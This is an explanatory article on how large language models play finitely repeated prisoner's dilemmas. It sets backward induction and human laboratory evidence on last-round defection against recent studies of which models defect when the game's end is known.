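# Language models in repeated games with a known end: last-round exploitation and opponent modelling

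## What is a repeated game with a known end, and how does a language model play one?

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as the player's own. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice in every round, so they can respond to what the others did in earlier rounds. The game has a known end if the players know from the start how many rounds there will be. Knowing this can change how people play, because fear of retaliation gives a player a reason to behave well, and nobody can retaliate after the last round.

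Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. A researcher can therefore describe a repeated game to a model in words, ask for a move, report the result and ask for the next move. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2023, often with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. They want to know whether a model will betray a cooperative partner once the partner can no longer retaliate, and what such a betrayal reveals about the model's ability to plan and to understand the other player.

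### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to an experiment of early 1950, in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it one hundred times in succession. It was a repeated game, then, before it had any prisoners in it. Those came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In his story the police hold two suspects, and each can either stay silent or testify against the other. Staying silent is cooperating (with the other suspect, that is), and testifying is defecting. Experiments replace the prison sentences with points:

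| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A defects | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

T, the temptation, is the 5 points a player gets for defecting when the other cooperates; R, the reward, is the 3 points each gets for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment, is the 1 point each gets for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's payoff", is the 0 points a player gets for cooperating when the other defects. A game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, and the dilemma depends only on that ordering. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and if B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, but if both defect they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

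The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are those of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, point out a further property of these numbers: taking turns does not pay. Two players who alternate between exploiting and being the victim earn 5 and 0 in successive rounds, or 2.5 on average, which is less than the 3 of steady cooperation. (Exploitation here means defecting against a partner whom one expects to cooperate.)

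### Repetition, and what the players know about the end

In a game with many rounds, a player who defects in one round may meet defection in the next. A single betrayal brings 2 extra points, but a long run of rounds at 1 point instead of 3 soon loses the player more than that. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) built a theory on this in *The evolution of cooperation*. They modelled pairs of individuals who meet on a probabilistic basis, and used the model and a computer tournament to show how cooperation through reciprocity can start in an asocial world and then persist.

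The argument works only if there are later rounds, so a great deal depends on the horizon, which is the number of rounds in the game, and on what the players know about it. Suppose two players know the game has ten rounds and have cooperated in the first nine, for 27 points each. No round follows the tenth, so A faces the same choice as in the single game, with 3 more points for cooperating or 5 for defecting if B still cooperates. Defecting here, called last-round defection, gives A a total of 32 instead of 30 and leaves B with 27. If both players expect this, the same reasoning applies to round nine and then to the rounds before it, which game theorists call backward induction.

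With a hidden horizon, players can't be sure which round is the last, so that calculation has no starting point. The rules may mention only "several rounds" or "at least ten rounds". With a random horizon, the game continues after each round with a given probability, called the continuation probability. If this probability has the same value δ after every round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or 2 rounds for δ = 0.5, 10 for δ = 0.9 and 100 for δ = 0.99. The expected number of remaining rounds is then the same in round 50 as in round 1. Some papers instead give the stopping probability, which is one minus the continuation probability. Pal and colleagues, for example, run versions in which the interaction ends after each round with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5.

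The horizon stated in the instructions may differ from the true one. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) state a 70 per cent chance of another round in their instructions, but every game runs for thirty rounds. Games with a true continuation probability of 70 per cent would last a little over three rounds on average, and about 3 in 100,000 would reach round thirty. The instructions also give the current round number, so an attentive player might begin to doubt the 70 per cent by round twenty. When play starts, however, the model has only the stated horizon to go on.

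### Programmed opponents

Many experiments pit the model against a short program that follows one rule throughout, a fixed strategy. This gives the experimenter control. Every model faces the same rule, and anyone can work out which reply to it earns the most. Five such programs recur:

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Cooperates in every round |
| Always-defect | Defects in every round |
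| Random | Cooperates with probability one half in each round |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates in round one, then copies the partner's previous move |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game |

The rule is fixed, but the moves need not be, since tit-for-tat and grim trigger depend on what the partner does. Here are the first four rounds of tit-for-tat against always-defect:

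| Round | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect | Points (tit-for-tat, always-defect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates in round one and scores 0 because its opponent defects. From round two on, it copies the opponent's previous defection, and both programs score 1 point a round. After four rounds tit-for-tat trails 3 to 8, and the whole gap comes from round one. Always-cooperate would have lost 0 to 20 against the same opponent.

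### A language model as a player

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that later work has adopted. The experimenter writes a prompt that describes the payoff table in sentences, lists the rounds so far, and asks for a choice. Once both players have answered, a program calculates the points, adds the round to the record, and sends the longer prompt for the next round. Akata and colleagues run ten rounds per game. Neither player's prompt contains the other's current move, so the two choices count as simultaneous even if one answer arrives first.

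The model's only record of earlier rounds is the one in its prompt. Tirapongprasert and colleagues include at most the ten most recent rounds, so by round fifteen the prompt no longer contains the opening moves.

In paraphrase, the prompt for the third round of a ten-round game might run like this:

> You will play ten rounds with one other player.
> In every round, each of you picks J or F without seeing the other's pick.
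> If you both pick J, you each get 3 points. If you both pick F, you each get 1 point. If your picks differ, the player who picked J gets 0 points and the player who picked F gets 5.
> In round 1, you both picked J. In round 2, you picked J and the other player picked F.
> It is now round 3. Answer with one letter.

The first line states the number of rounds. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a study of 25 models, Affonso (2026) words it as "You will play 10 rounds in total with the same player". Pal and colleagues change only this line between two versions of their game, so that the interaction lasts 10 rounds in one and at least 10 in the other. If a model reliably plays the two versions differently, the horizon is the likely cause. The paraphrased prompt does not include the words "last round", so a model has to connect the total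 in the first line with the round number near the bottom to know that round ten is the last. Affonso makes that easier by numbering the first round as "round 1 of 10".

In this example, J means cooperating and F means defecting, but the model has to infer this from the points. Akata and colleagues chose neutral letters so that the names of the options would not affect the result. Affonso draws one of six pairs of letters for each game and shuffles the order of the two options, in case a model favours a certain letter or the option listed first. Tirapongprasert and colleagues name their options Cooperate and Defect but leave out the name of the game. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are standard in a large literature, so a model trained on that literature may recognise the game even when the options have neutral names.

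The opponent can be a fixed strategy, another copy of the same model (self-play) or a different model (cross-play). Play between models more closely resembles what would happen if companies let these systems deal with each other, but the results are harder to interpret because a model that defects often may only be responding to its partner's defections.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so one game is weak evidence of how it plays. Experimenters usually repeat each pairing and report how often the model cooperated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Akata and colleagues set it to 0, which makes the answers nearly repeatable, and Affonso set it to 1.

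Pal and colleagues add a method that needs no opponent. They describe an invented previous round to the model and ask for its next move. Each model answers 50 times in each of five situations: the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. How often the model cooperates in each situation defines its strategy. Tit-for-tat, for instance, cooperates in the opening round and after every round in which the partner cooperated, and defects otherwise. From these frequencies one can calculate how the model would fare against any opponent. The prompts don't mention a final round, however, so Pal and colleagues use actual play to study the end of the game.

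Some researchers also keep the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before it gives its choice. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ask their model to think step by step and finish with a line that names the action. Pal and colleagues ask for a single character and no explanation, but they run OpenAI's GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to high, so the model may still reason before it answers. Researchers dispute whether a trace reflects the computation that led to the choice. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge this dispute and try to get around it by also measuring the model's internal activity.

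### Three separate abilities

Suppose a model cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. One could read a lot into this: the model knew the end was coming, it had its partner down as a trusting sort, and it understood that the partner expected cooperation once more. The defection alone is evidence for much less than that. Compare what three plans earn over ten rounds against each of the fixed strategies (for the random opponent the figures are averages):

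| Opponent | Cooperate in all ten rounds | Cooperate in nine, defect in the tenth | Defect in all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 32 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 32 | 14 |
| Random | 15 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 1 | 10 |

In every row, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in round ten scores between 1 and 2 points more than one who cooperates throughout. A player can therefore exploit a known end without understanding the opponent. Pal and colleagues likewise call last-round defection optimal whatever a player believes about the other side. A model only has to identify how many rounds there are, identify when it has reached the last one, and infer that the opponent cannot respond afterwards.

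Defecting from the start is a different kind of decision because the best choice depends on the opponent. It earns 50 points against always-cooperate, the most anyone can get, but only 14 against tit-for-tat. To choose well, a player has to identify the opponent, which means inferring from its past moves what rule it follows, and then play the best response, the strategy that earns the most against that rule. An opponent model is any information a player draws from past play and uses to predict the opponent's moves. It can be as simple as a count of past defections, and it is useful whether or not the end is known.

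Identifying an opponent's strategy is hard because always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all look the same to a partner who has only ever cooperated. The partner can tell them apart only by defecting, which ends cooperation for good if the opponent is playing grim trigger. A model that waits until round ten to defect on always-cooperate has passed up 18 points, and its play doesn't show that it knew which strategy it was facing.

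Theory of mind is the ability to infer another's beliefs, intentions or goals. The fixed strategies have no beliefs, so they cannot test whether a model infers them. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses opponents that do have beliefs, in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two options. The seeker wins a point when the two choices match and loses one when they differ, and the hider's points are the reverse. Some of the simulated opponents keep an explicit estimate of what the model will do next and revise it after every round. Suppose such an opponent is hiding and has gone left in eight of ten rounds. A model can predict another left by counting, but it infers a belief only if it works out that the opponent goes left because it expects the model to look on the right. The opponent's program records its true estimate, so Xie and colleagues can separately score the model's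 report of that belief, its forecast of the next move and the points it wins. In the prisoner's dilemma, the matching inference would be that the partner still expects cooperation in round ten, but a model can collect its 5 points then without making this inference.

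## What does equilibrium analysis predict, and how do people play?

To profit from betraying a partner in the last round, a player only needs to know that it is the last. Betrayal in an earlier round is harder to justify because it gives up any cooperation the partner would have offered next. Equilibrium analysis shows how much a player must assume about the partner to justify betrayal in each round. If both players make all of these assumptions, it predicts that they will never cooperate.

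### The backward-induction proof

A strategy in a repeated game is a plan that specifies a move in every round for every possible history of play. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. They form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each is also a best response to the other from any point in the game onward, including points the players would never reach by following their strategies. This excludes empty threats, such as a punishment that a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came.

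Suppose that a prisoner's dilemma lasts N rounds and that both players know N. The proof starts at the end.

1. In round N, no choice can change the points from earlier rounds, and no later rounds follow. The players face a single prisoner's dilemma, so both defect, whatever has happened before.
2. Take an earlier round t, and suppose that both players will defect in every later round whatever happens in round t. Each then earns P in each of the N − t later rounds, so the choice in round t affects only the points for round t. Defecting earns more of those in either case, so both players defect in round t too.
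3. Step 2 applies to round N − 1, then to round N − 2, and so on back to round 1.

No other pair of strategies survives, so defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect outcome. With the standard payoffs, each player earns 10 points over ten rounds, compared with 30 if both had always cooperated. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, use this prediction as the benchmark for their experiments. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove the same result for a donation game, in which one player at a time decides whether to give up some payoff so that another gains more. Their players change partners every round, and the result holds even if everyone can see everyone else's record, because a good reputation is worth nothing in the last round and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

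Cooperation is also ruled out in Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect. Suppose an equilibrium included some cooperation, and consider the last round in which either player cooperates with any probability. That player would gain immediately by defecting in that round instead. Both players were already going to defect in every later round, so a player who keeps defecting can't earn less than P in any of them. The change therefore raises that player's total payoff, which means the strategies were not in equilibrium.

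Backward induction predicts defection in every round, but it needs more assumptions for earlier rounds. In round ten of ten, player A only has to want more points and know that the game is about to end. In round nine, A also has to expect B to defect in round ten whatever A does now. In round eight, A has to expect B to defect in round nine, which B will do only if B expects A to defect in round ten. By round one there are nine such layers of expectation. Only the last-round prediction needs no model of the opponent, so "defect in every round" is a much stronger claim than "defect in the last round", although textbooks derive the two together.

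### What each round of betrayal is worth

The difference shows up in the points. Suppose a player cooperates up to some round and defects from then on, in a ten-round game with the standard payoffs:

| First defection | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 30 |
| Round 10 | 32 | 32 |
| Round 9 | 30 | 34 |
| Round 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Round 1 | 14 | 50 |

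Moving the first defection from round ten to round nine costs 2 points against tit-for-tat and brings in 2 more against always-cooperate. A player who defects against tit-for-tat in the last two rounds collects 24 points in the first eight, then 5, then 1, which makes 30. The extra round of betrayal has eaten the whole profit. (The totals against grim trigger are the same as those against tit-for-tat.)

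Finding out which opponent one faces also loses the player points. A player could defect in round one as a test, then cooperate in round two and see how the opponent responds. Against tit-for-tat, this loses almost nothing. The player earns 5, then 0, then 3 in each of seven rounds, then 5 for defecting in round ten, for a total of 31. Against always-cooperate, the player learns that the opponent never retaliates and can defect from round three on, for a total of 48. If the opponent is grim trigger, however, the player finishes with 13.

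The partner may also be planning to defect. If the partner means to cooperate through round nine and defect in round ten, a player who also waits until round ten gets 28, and one who defects in round nine gets 30. Embrey and colleagues use the term "threshold strategy" for a plan to cooperate until a fixed round, as long as the partner does, and then defect for good. The best response to a threshold strategy is another one with its threshold one round earlier. Repeating this step moves the threshold from round ten to nine, then eight, and so on, which is backward induction again, with each player trying to defect before the other.

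How early to defect therefore depends on what the player believes about the partner, and for round nine the belief has an exact threshold. Suppose both players have cooperated for eight rounds and the opponent will cooperate in round nine whatever type it is. With probability m the opponent is tit-for-tat. Otherwise it will defect in round ten regardless. The player intends to defect in round ten and only has to decide about round nine:

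- Cooperating in round nine earns 3, and then 5 with probability m or 1 with probability 1 − m. The expected total for the two rounds is 4 + 4m.
- Defecting in round nine earns 5, and then 1, because tit-for-tat retaliates and the other type defects anyway. The total is 6.

Cooperating in round nine is at least as good as defecting if 4 + 4m is at least 6, which means m must be at least one half. For general payoffs, m must be at least (T − R)/(T − P).

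Now suppose the opponent might also play always-cooperate, with probability a. This opponent cooperates in round ten whatever happened in round nine, so both plans gain 4a points and the condition on m doesn't change. So only the chance of retaliation gives a self-interested player a reason to wait.

### Why rational players might cooperate anyway

The proof assumes that each player is certain the other is rational and wants only points. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) drops that certainty. Suppose A thinks there is a small chance that B simply plays tit-for-tat. A calculating B then has a reason to play like tit-for-tat, because the first defection would reveal that B is calculating, and both would defect from then on. As long as B plays this way, A can't rule out that B is a tit-for-tat player, so A has a reason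 to cooperate too. As the end approaches, fewer rounds of cooperation are left to protect, and at some point B gains more by defecting. The paper shows that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the initial doubt but not on the length of the game, so a long enough game is mostly cooperative.

A small doubt is enough, even though round nine requires a belief of one half, because the belief can grow during play. Suppose A starts round eight thinking that B is tit-for-tat with probability 0.2, and that a calculating B would cooperate in that round only one time in four. If B cooperates, the probability that B is tit-for-tat rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), which is one half.

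Affonso uses this model to interpret language models that cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. The pattern is consistent with the model, but it is equally consistent with the plain last-round argument, which does not involve reputation.

Limiting what a strategy can do can also make cooperation an equilibrium. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, treated each strategy as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. A machine needs ten states to cooperate nine times and defect the tenth time against a partner who always cooperates, because it has to count the rounds. A machine with nine states that ever defects against such a partner must do so by round nine. Against grim trigger this earns at most 30, the same as cooperating throughout,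 so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between machines with too few states to count the rounds. A language model whose prompt includes the round number does not need to count, so this result does not explain why it would cooperate.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) derives cooperation from a related restriction, which it calls simple Nash equilibrium. Each player picks one probability of following a rule, such as grim trigger, and must use it at every decision. A player can't plan to defect only in the last round, because raising the chance of defection there raises it equally in every earlier round. If a player rarely departs from the rule, the first departure falls on average in the middle of the N-round game, leaving (N − 1)/2 rounds of punishment. Always following grim trigger is therefore a simple Nash equilibrium if (N − 1)(R − P) is at least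 2(T − R), which holds for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in any game of three or more rounds.

This theorem is correct for players who can't treat the last round differently. It doesn't contradict the proof by backward induction, because that proof depends on the move the restriction removes. Whether the theorem describes a given player is an empirical question, and a single clean defection in round ten would be evidence that it does not.

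Radner (1986) made the less drastic assumption that players are content to get close to the best possible result. Someone who cooperates to the end with a grim-trigger partner gives up 2 points out of 32. Over a hundred rounds the loss is still 2 points, now out of 302, and a player might not bother to avoid it.

Finally, the horizon may be random. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ and the partner plays grim trigger. Always cooperating earns R/(1 − δ) on average, and defecting from now on earns T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is again one half; at δ = 0.5 both plans earn 6. The formula is the same as for round nine because a player who postpones defection by one round again gives up T − R now for a chance of gaining T − P in the next. That chance depends on whether the partner will still be open to exploitation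 when the end is known, and on whether there will be a next round when the end is random. Zhu and colleagues find that cooperation can last in the endless version of their donation game if players can observe one another's records and the weight they give to the next round is at least the cost of helping divided by its benefit. The formula gives the same ratio when applied to the payoffs of a donation game.

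That condition makes cooperation possible without making it likely. Always defecting is also an equilibrium for both players, at any δ. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) showed that equilibrium puts virtually no restrictions on what an observer might see over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Ten rounds of play can therefore hardly count as evidence against equilibrium when the horizon is random, but they can when the end is known. This is why experimenters who want a sharp prediction tell players when the game will stop.

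### How people play

Economists usually have each person play many repeated games in a row with changing partners, so they can watch people learn. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 students at Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds each. (A "supergame" is one whole repeated game.) Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs a round, and mutual defection paid 10. A player who betrayed a cooperating partner got 145, and the partner lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices over an intercom, and wrote down their reason for each choice.

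In the first five games, only about 18 per cent of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then either continued to the end or fell into lasting defection. In the last five games, 96 per cent did. Once the students had learned this pattern, they began to defect earlier. The average round in which they intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, counting "never" as round 11. By the last game, group averages ranged from 5.5 to 9.0. In 198 of 621 cases the partner defected first, so Selten and Stoecker inferred the player's intention from the written reasons or, in 114 of those cases, estimated it from stated expectations and earlier behaviour.

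In Selten and Stoecker's explanation, players adjust to what happened in the previous game and don't reason about their partner's reasoning. A player whose partner defected first tends to plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A player who defected first sometimes plans to defect later, since the partner might have gone on cooperating. Selten and Stoecker calculated that, in a very large population, raising the probability of moving earlier after a partner's defection from 0.264 to 0.265, with the model's other two probabilities held fixed, would shift the final pattern from defection near the end to defection near the beginning.

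Selten and Stoecker also objected to the reputation model. It predicts that players will cooperate until near the end and then defect, from the first game onward, but their students had to learn to cooperate before they learned to defect near the end. They did not think that a simple liking for cooperation could explain the results either, since most players stopped cooperating when defection paid more. Three students did cooperate to the end on principle, and said so in their written reasons.

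Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the reputation model by varying what people could believe about their partners. *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes the design. One group played 20 ten-round games with other people, and another played 200 single rounds with changing partners. Two more groups played 20 ten-round games in which the partner might be a computer running tit-for-tat. The chance of this was 50 per cent in one group and 0.1 per cent in the other. People cooperated most in the group with the 50 per cent chance and least in the single rounds. By the end of the experiment, all three groups playing ten-round games cooperated more than 60 per cent of the time in round one and less than 10 per cent in round ten.

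This is good evidence that beliefs about the partner affect cooperation, which any version of the reputation model requires. But Andreoni and Miller also found that in two of the groups the first defection came later as players gained experience, moving from before round two to after round five, whereas Selten and Stoecker had found that it came earlier with experience.

Embrey and colleagues tried to resolve the contradiction. They obtained the original data from five experiments with a total of 340 people: Andreoni and Miller; Dal Bó (2005); Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996); Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006); and Friedman and Oprea (2012). The table compares each person's first game with their last. Ranges in the table cover versions with different payoffs.

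| Experiment | Rounds per game | Cooperation in the last round, first game → last game | Average round of first defection, first game → last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | 2 | 10–17% → 5–11% | 1.2–1.4 → 1.1–1.2 |
| Dal Bó | 4 | 20–25% → 8–12% | 1.8–2.0 → 1.6 |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 23–37% → 3–23% | 2.3–3.1 → 3.5–6.1 |
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 14% → 0% | 1.5 → 5.5 |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 22% → 7% | 3.2 → 7.4 |
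| Cooper and colleagues | 10 | 20% → 27% | 4.6 → 5.5 |

Cooperation in the last round mostly falls towards zero. Cooper and colleagues ran only two games per person, so their players had little chance to learn. But in the longer games the first defection comes later, which looks like the opposite of unravelling.

Embrey and colleagues attribute this to the erratic play of beginners, who switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Many of their first defections are stray ones in round one or two. With practice, they settle into threshold strategies. The stray defections disappear, which makes the average first defection later, even as deliberate defections near the end gradually move earlier. In every experiment with eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the players played in line with a threshold strategy in their first game, but more than three quarters did by their last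 game in all but one version.

Their experiment, with students at New York University, ran long enough to separate the two changes. Each student played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult. In the easy eight-round games, cooperation in round one rose from 80 per cent in the first 15 games to 88 per cent in the later ones, while cooperation in the last round fell from 9 to 3 per cent. The average round of first defection stayed at 5.3. But among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

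So cooperation between people does unravel, but slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and used it to simulate a thousand games of the easy eight-round version. First-round cooperation was falling but still above 80 per cent after far more games than any laboratory session could cover. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar found a similar pattern in simulated evolution, where cooperation can flourish for a long time before it eventually dies out. He attributed the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to the restricted set of strategies Axelrod allowed.

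Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) came closest to observing long-run play directly. They recruited 94 people online to play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. Embrey and colleagues report that the first defection came earlier in the game as players gained experience, but had mostly stopped shifting by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even though this cost them a significant amount. Those players gave the others a reason to delay defecting, much as tit-for-tat does in the reputation model, but they were real people and there were many of them.

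Embrey and colleagues propose that people cooperate more in longer games because the extra rounds make cooperation a better bet. Suppose a partner plays either grim trigger or always-defect. With the standard payoffs and ten rounds, grim trigger earns 30 against grim trigger and 9 against always-defect, while always-defect earns 14 and 10. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice once the chance of meeting another grim trigger exceeds 1 in 17. In a four-round game, the chance has to exceed 1 in 5. Many researchers had assumed instead that people cooperate more in longer games because reasoning back through ten rounds is harder than reasoning back through four, but this evidence counts against that explanation.

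They tested this by choosing payoffs so that the break-even probability was the same, about 41 per cent, in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round one. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation in round one. The round-one cooperation rates were statistically indistinguishable, mostly between 40 and 60 per cent in both games. Early cooperation is weak evidence that a player can't reason backwards, because the player may just think a cooperative partner is likely enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

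Dal Bó's experiment shows that people respond to whether a game has a known end, and not only to its expected length. He compared games of exactly two or four rounds with randomly ending games of the same expected length, which continued after each round with probability one half or three quarters. First-round cooperation was much higher in the randomly ending games. Players also seem to anticipate this difference in others. In a laboratory experiment with both kinds of game, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked people what they expected their partner to do. Their expectations were generally accurate and developed differently in the two kinds of game.

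Defecting early can be the right choice for a player with accurate beliefs about opponents. By the end of Embrey and colleagues' experiment with the easy eight-round version, the best plan against the students they had recruited was to defect first in round five or six. But people don't appear to carry the reasoning very far. Kagel and McGee (2016) had pairs of players share one role and discuss their moves, and found that the teams tried to defect one round before the opponent without allowing for the opponent planning the same. Some cooperation also comes from a persistent bias towards cooperating rather than from belief or calculation. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against robot opponents, links cognitive differences between players to how close they came to optimal play, and other personal differences to this bias.

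People cooperate less in the final round as they gain experience, so it is hard to use a single "human rate" as a standard for language models. Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round at 10 to 20 per cent. That is about right for people in their first game, but most of the experienced players in the table are below it, and in the new experiment by Embrey and colleagues the average over the later games was 3.6 per cent. A model with no memory of earlier games resembles a first-time player in that respect, but its training data may have included more about the prisoner's dilemma than the Bielefeld students had read.

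Last-round defection means defecting in the last round after cooperating up to that point. The rate of cooperation in the last round doesn't measure this, because pairs who began defecting in round six and were still defecting in round ten also lower it.

### What a defection is evidence of

An experimenter sees only moves, and the same move can come from different reasoning. The table covers a game with a known end and a partner who has cooperated so far. In the last row, the player has also met several kinds of opponent.

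| Observation | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Defection in the last round only | The player treats the last round differently, especially if the defection disappears when the end is hidden | An opponent model, a belief about the partner, or any backward reasoning beyond the last step |
| First defection a round or more before the end | If it recurs in the same round and moves when the stated end moves, the player is acting on the approaching end, perhaps because it expects a betrayal | That the player has such an expectation, or that it is correct: a learned habit gives the same moves, and against tit-for-tat the early defection loses points |
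| Sustained defection against always-cooperate, but not against tit-for-tat or grim trigger | The player can tell from the moves which opponent will not retaliate | Use of the known end, since this also pays when the end is hidden; or theory of mind, since remembering what followed an earlier defection is enough |

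## Which language models defect in the last round?

In an experiment published in January 2026, Pal and colleagues tested five language models in repeated games with a known end and with a hidden end. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The other four models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### One changed line in the prompt

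Each model played the other four and a copy of itself, for fifteen pairings in total. When the prompt gave the length as at least 10 rounds, every model cooperated in every round. With exactly 10 rounds, GPT-5 defected in round 10 of every game it played and never earlier, while the other four models cooperated in every round.

GPT-5 therefore beat each of the other models by 32 points to 27, but two copies of GPT-5 playing each other got only 28 points each, instead of the 30 they would have got by cooperating in every round.

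No partner had defected in the first nine rounds, so GPT-5 had nothing to retaliate for, and the two versions of the prompt differed in only one line. This is good evidence that GPT-5 was responding to the horizon. It is weaker evidence of how often GPT-5 would do so with other wordings, because Pal and colleagues used one neutral prompt and settings that make the models' answers nearly the same each time.

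The other four models' cooperation in round ten is harder to interpret. Pal and colleagues call it a failure to exploit the opponent, and write that these models did not defect even "when informed that the current round is the final one". But the model has to infer from the round number in the prompt that no more rounds follow. GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, could work this out before giving its one-letter answer, while GPT-4o had to answer immediately.

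### Twenty-five models and three patterns

Affonso's April 2026 study covers many more models, but they are harder to compare because it tested two groups differently. Sixteen models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, played against each other, themselves and fixed strategies, with five games planned for each combination. Nine frontier models, the most capable and expensive in the study, played only against fixed strategies, with one game for each combination. All the models knew the number of rounds.

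The last-round figures combine what Affonso calls cooperation games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. The other six include public goods games, in which several players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Affonso describes three patterns in these figures:

- "Terminal cooperators" still cooperate more than half the time in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 start at about 100 per cent and finish at 56.3 and 56.9 per cent.
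- "Strategic exploiters" cooperate until the last round and then stop. Gemini 3 Pro stays above 54 per cent through round nine and falls to 0 in round ten.
- "Unconditional defectors" hardly cooperate at all. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model in the study, never gets above 2.7 per cent in any round.

The round-by-round figures are more informative than the labels:

| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Change from round 9 to round 10, in percentage points |
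|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | −29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% | −30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | −46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | −54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% | −5 |
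| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | −1 |

To count as a strategic exploiter, a model must cooperate more than 50 per cent of the time in round nine and less than 10 per cent in round ten. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet this definition, although both stop cooperating in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits none of the three labels, and its cooperation rate falls by almost half. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated so little before the last round that their cooperation could hardly fall further.

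### What a rate of 57 per cent means

Many of Claude Opus 4.6's opponents were themselves defecting, so its 43 per cent last-round defection rate in the table does not measure how often it betrayed a cooperating partner. A model that answers defection with defection will have a low cooperation rate in round ten even if the known end has no effect on its play.

To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose a player uses tit-for-tat against each of the thirteen fixed prisoner's dilemma strategies Affonso lists, and ignores the known end of the game. Suppose also that any strategy whose opening move Affonso doesn't specify starts by cooperating. Eight of the thirteen never defect first, so the player cooperates with them throughout. The player defects against always-defect from round two on. "Suspicious" tit-for-tat defects in round one and then copies the player's previous move, so the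 two take turns defecting until the game ends. The player's average cooperation rate across all thirteen opponents is 100 per cent in round one, 73 per cent in round two, 88 per cent in round nine and 73 per cent in round ten.

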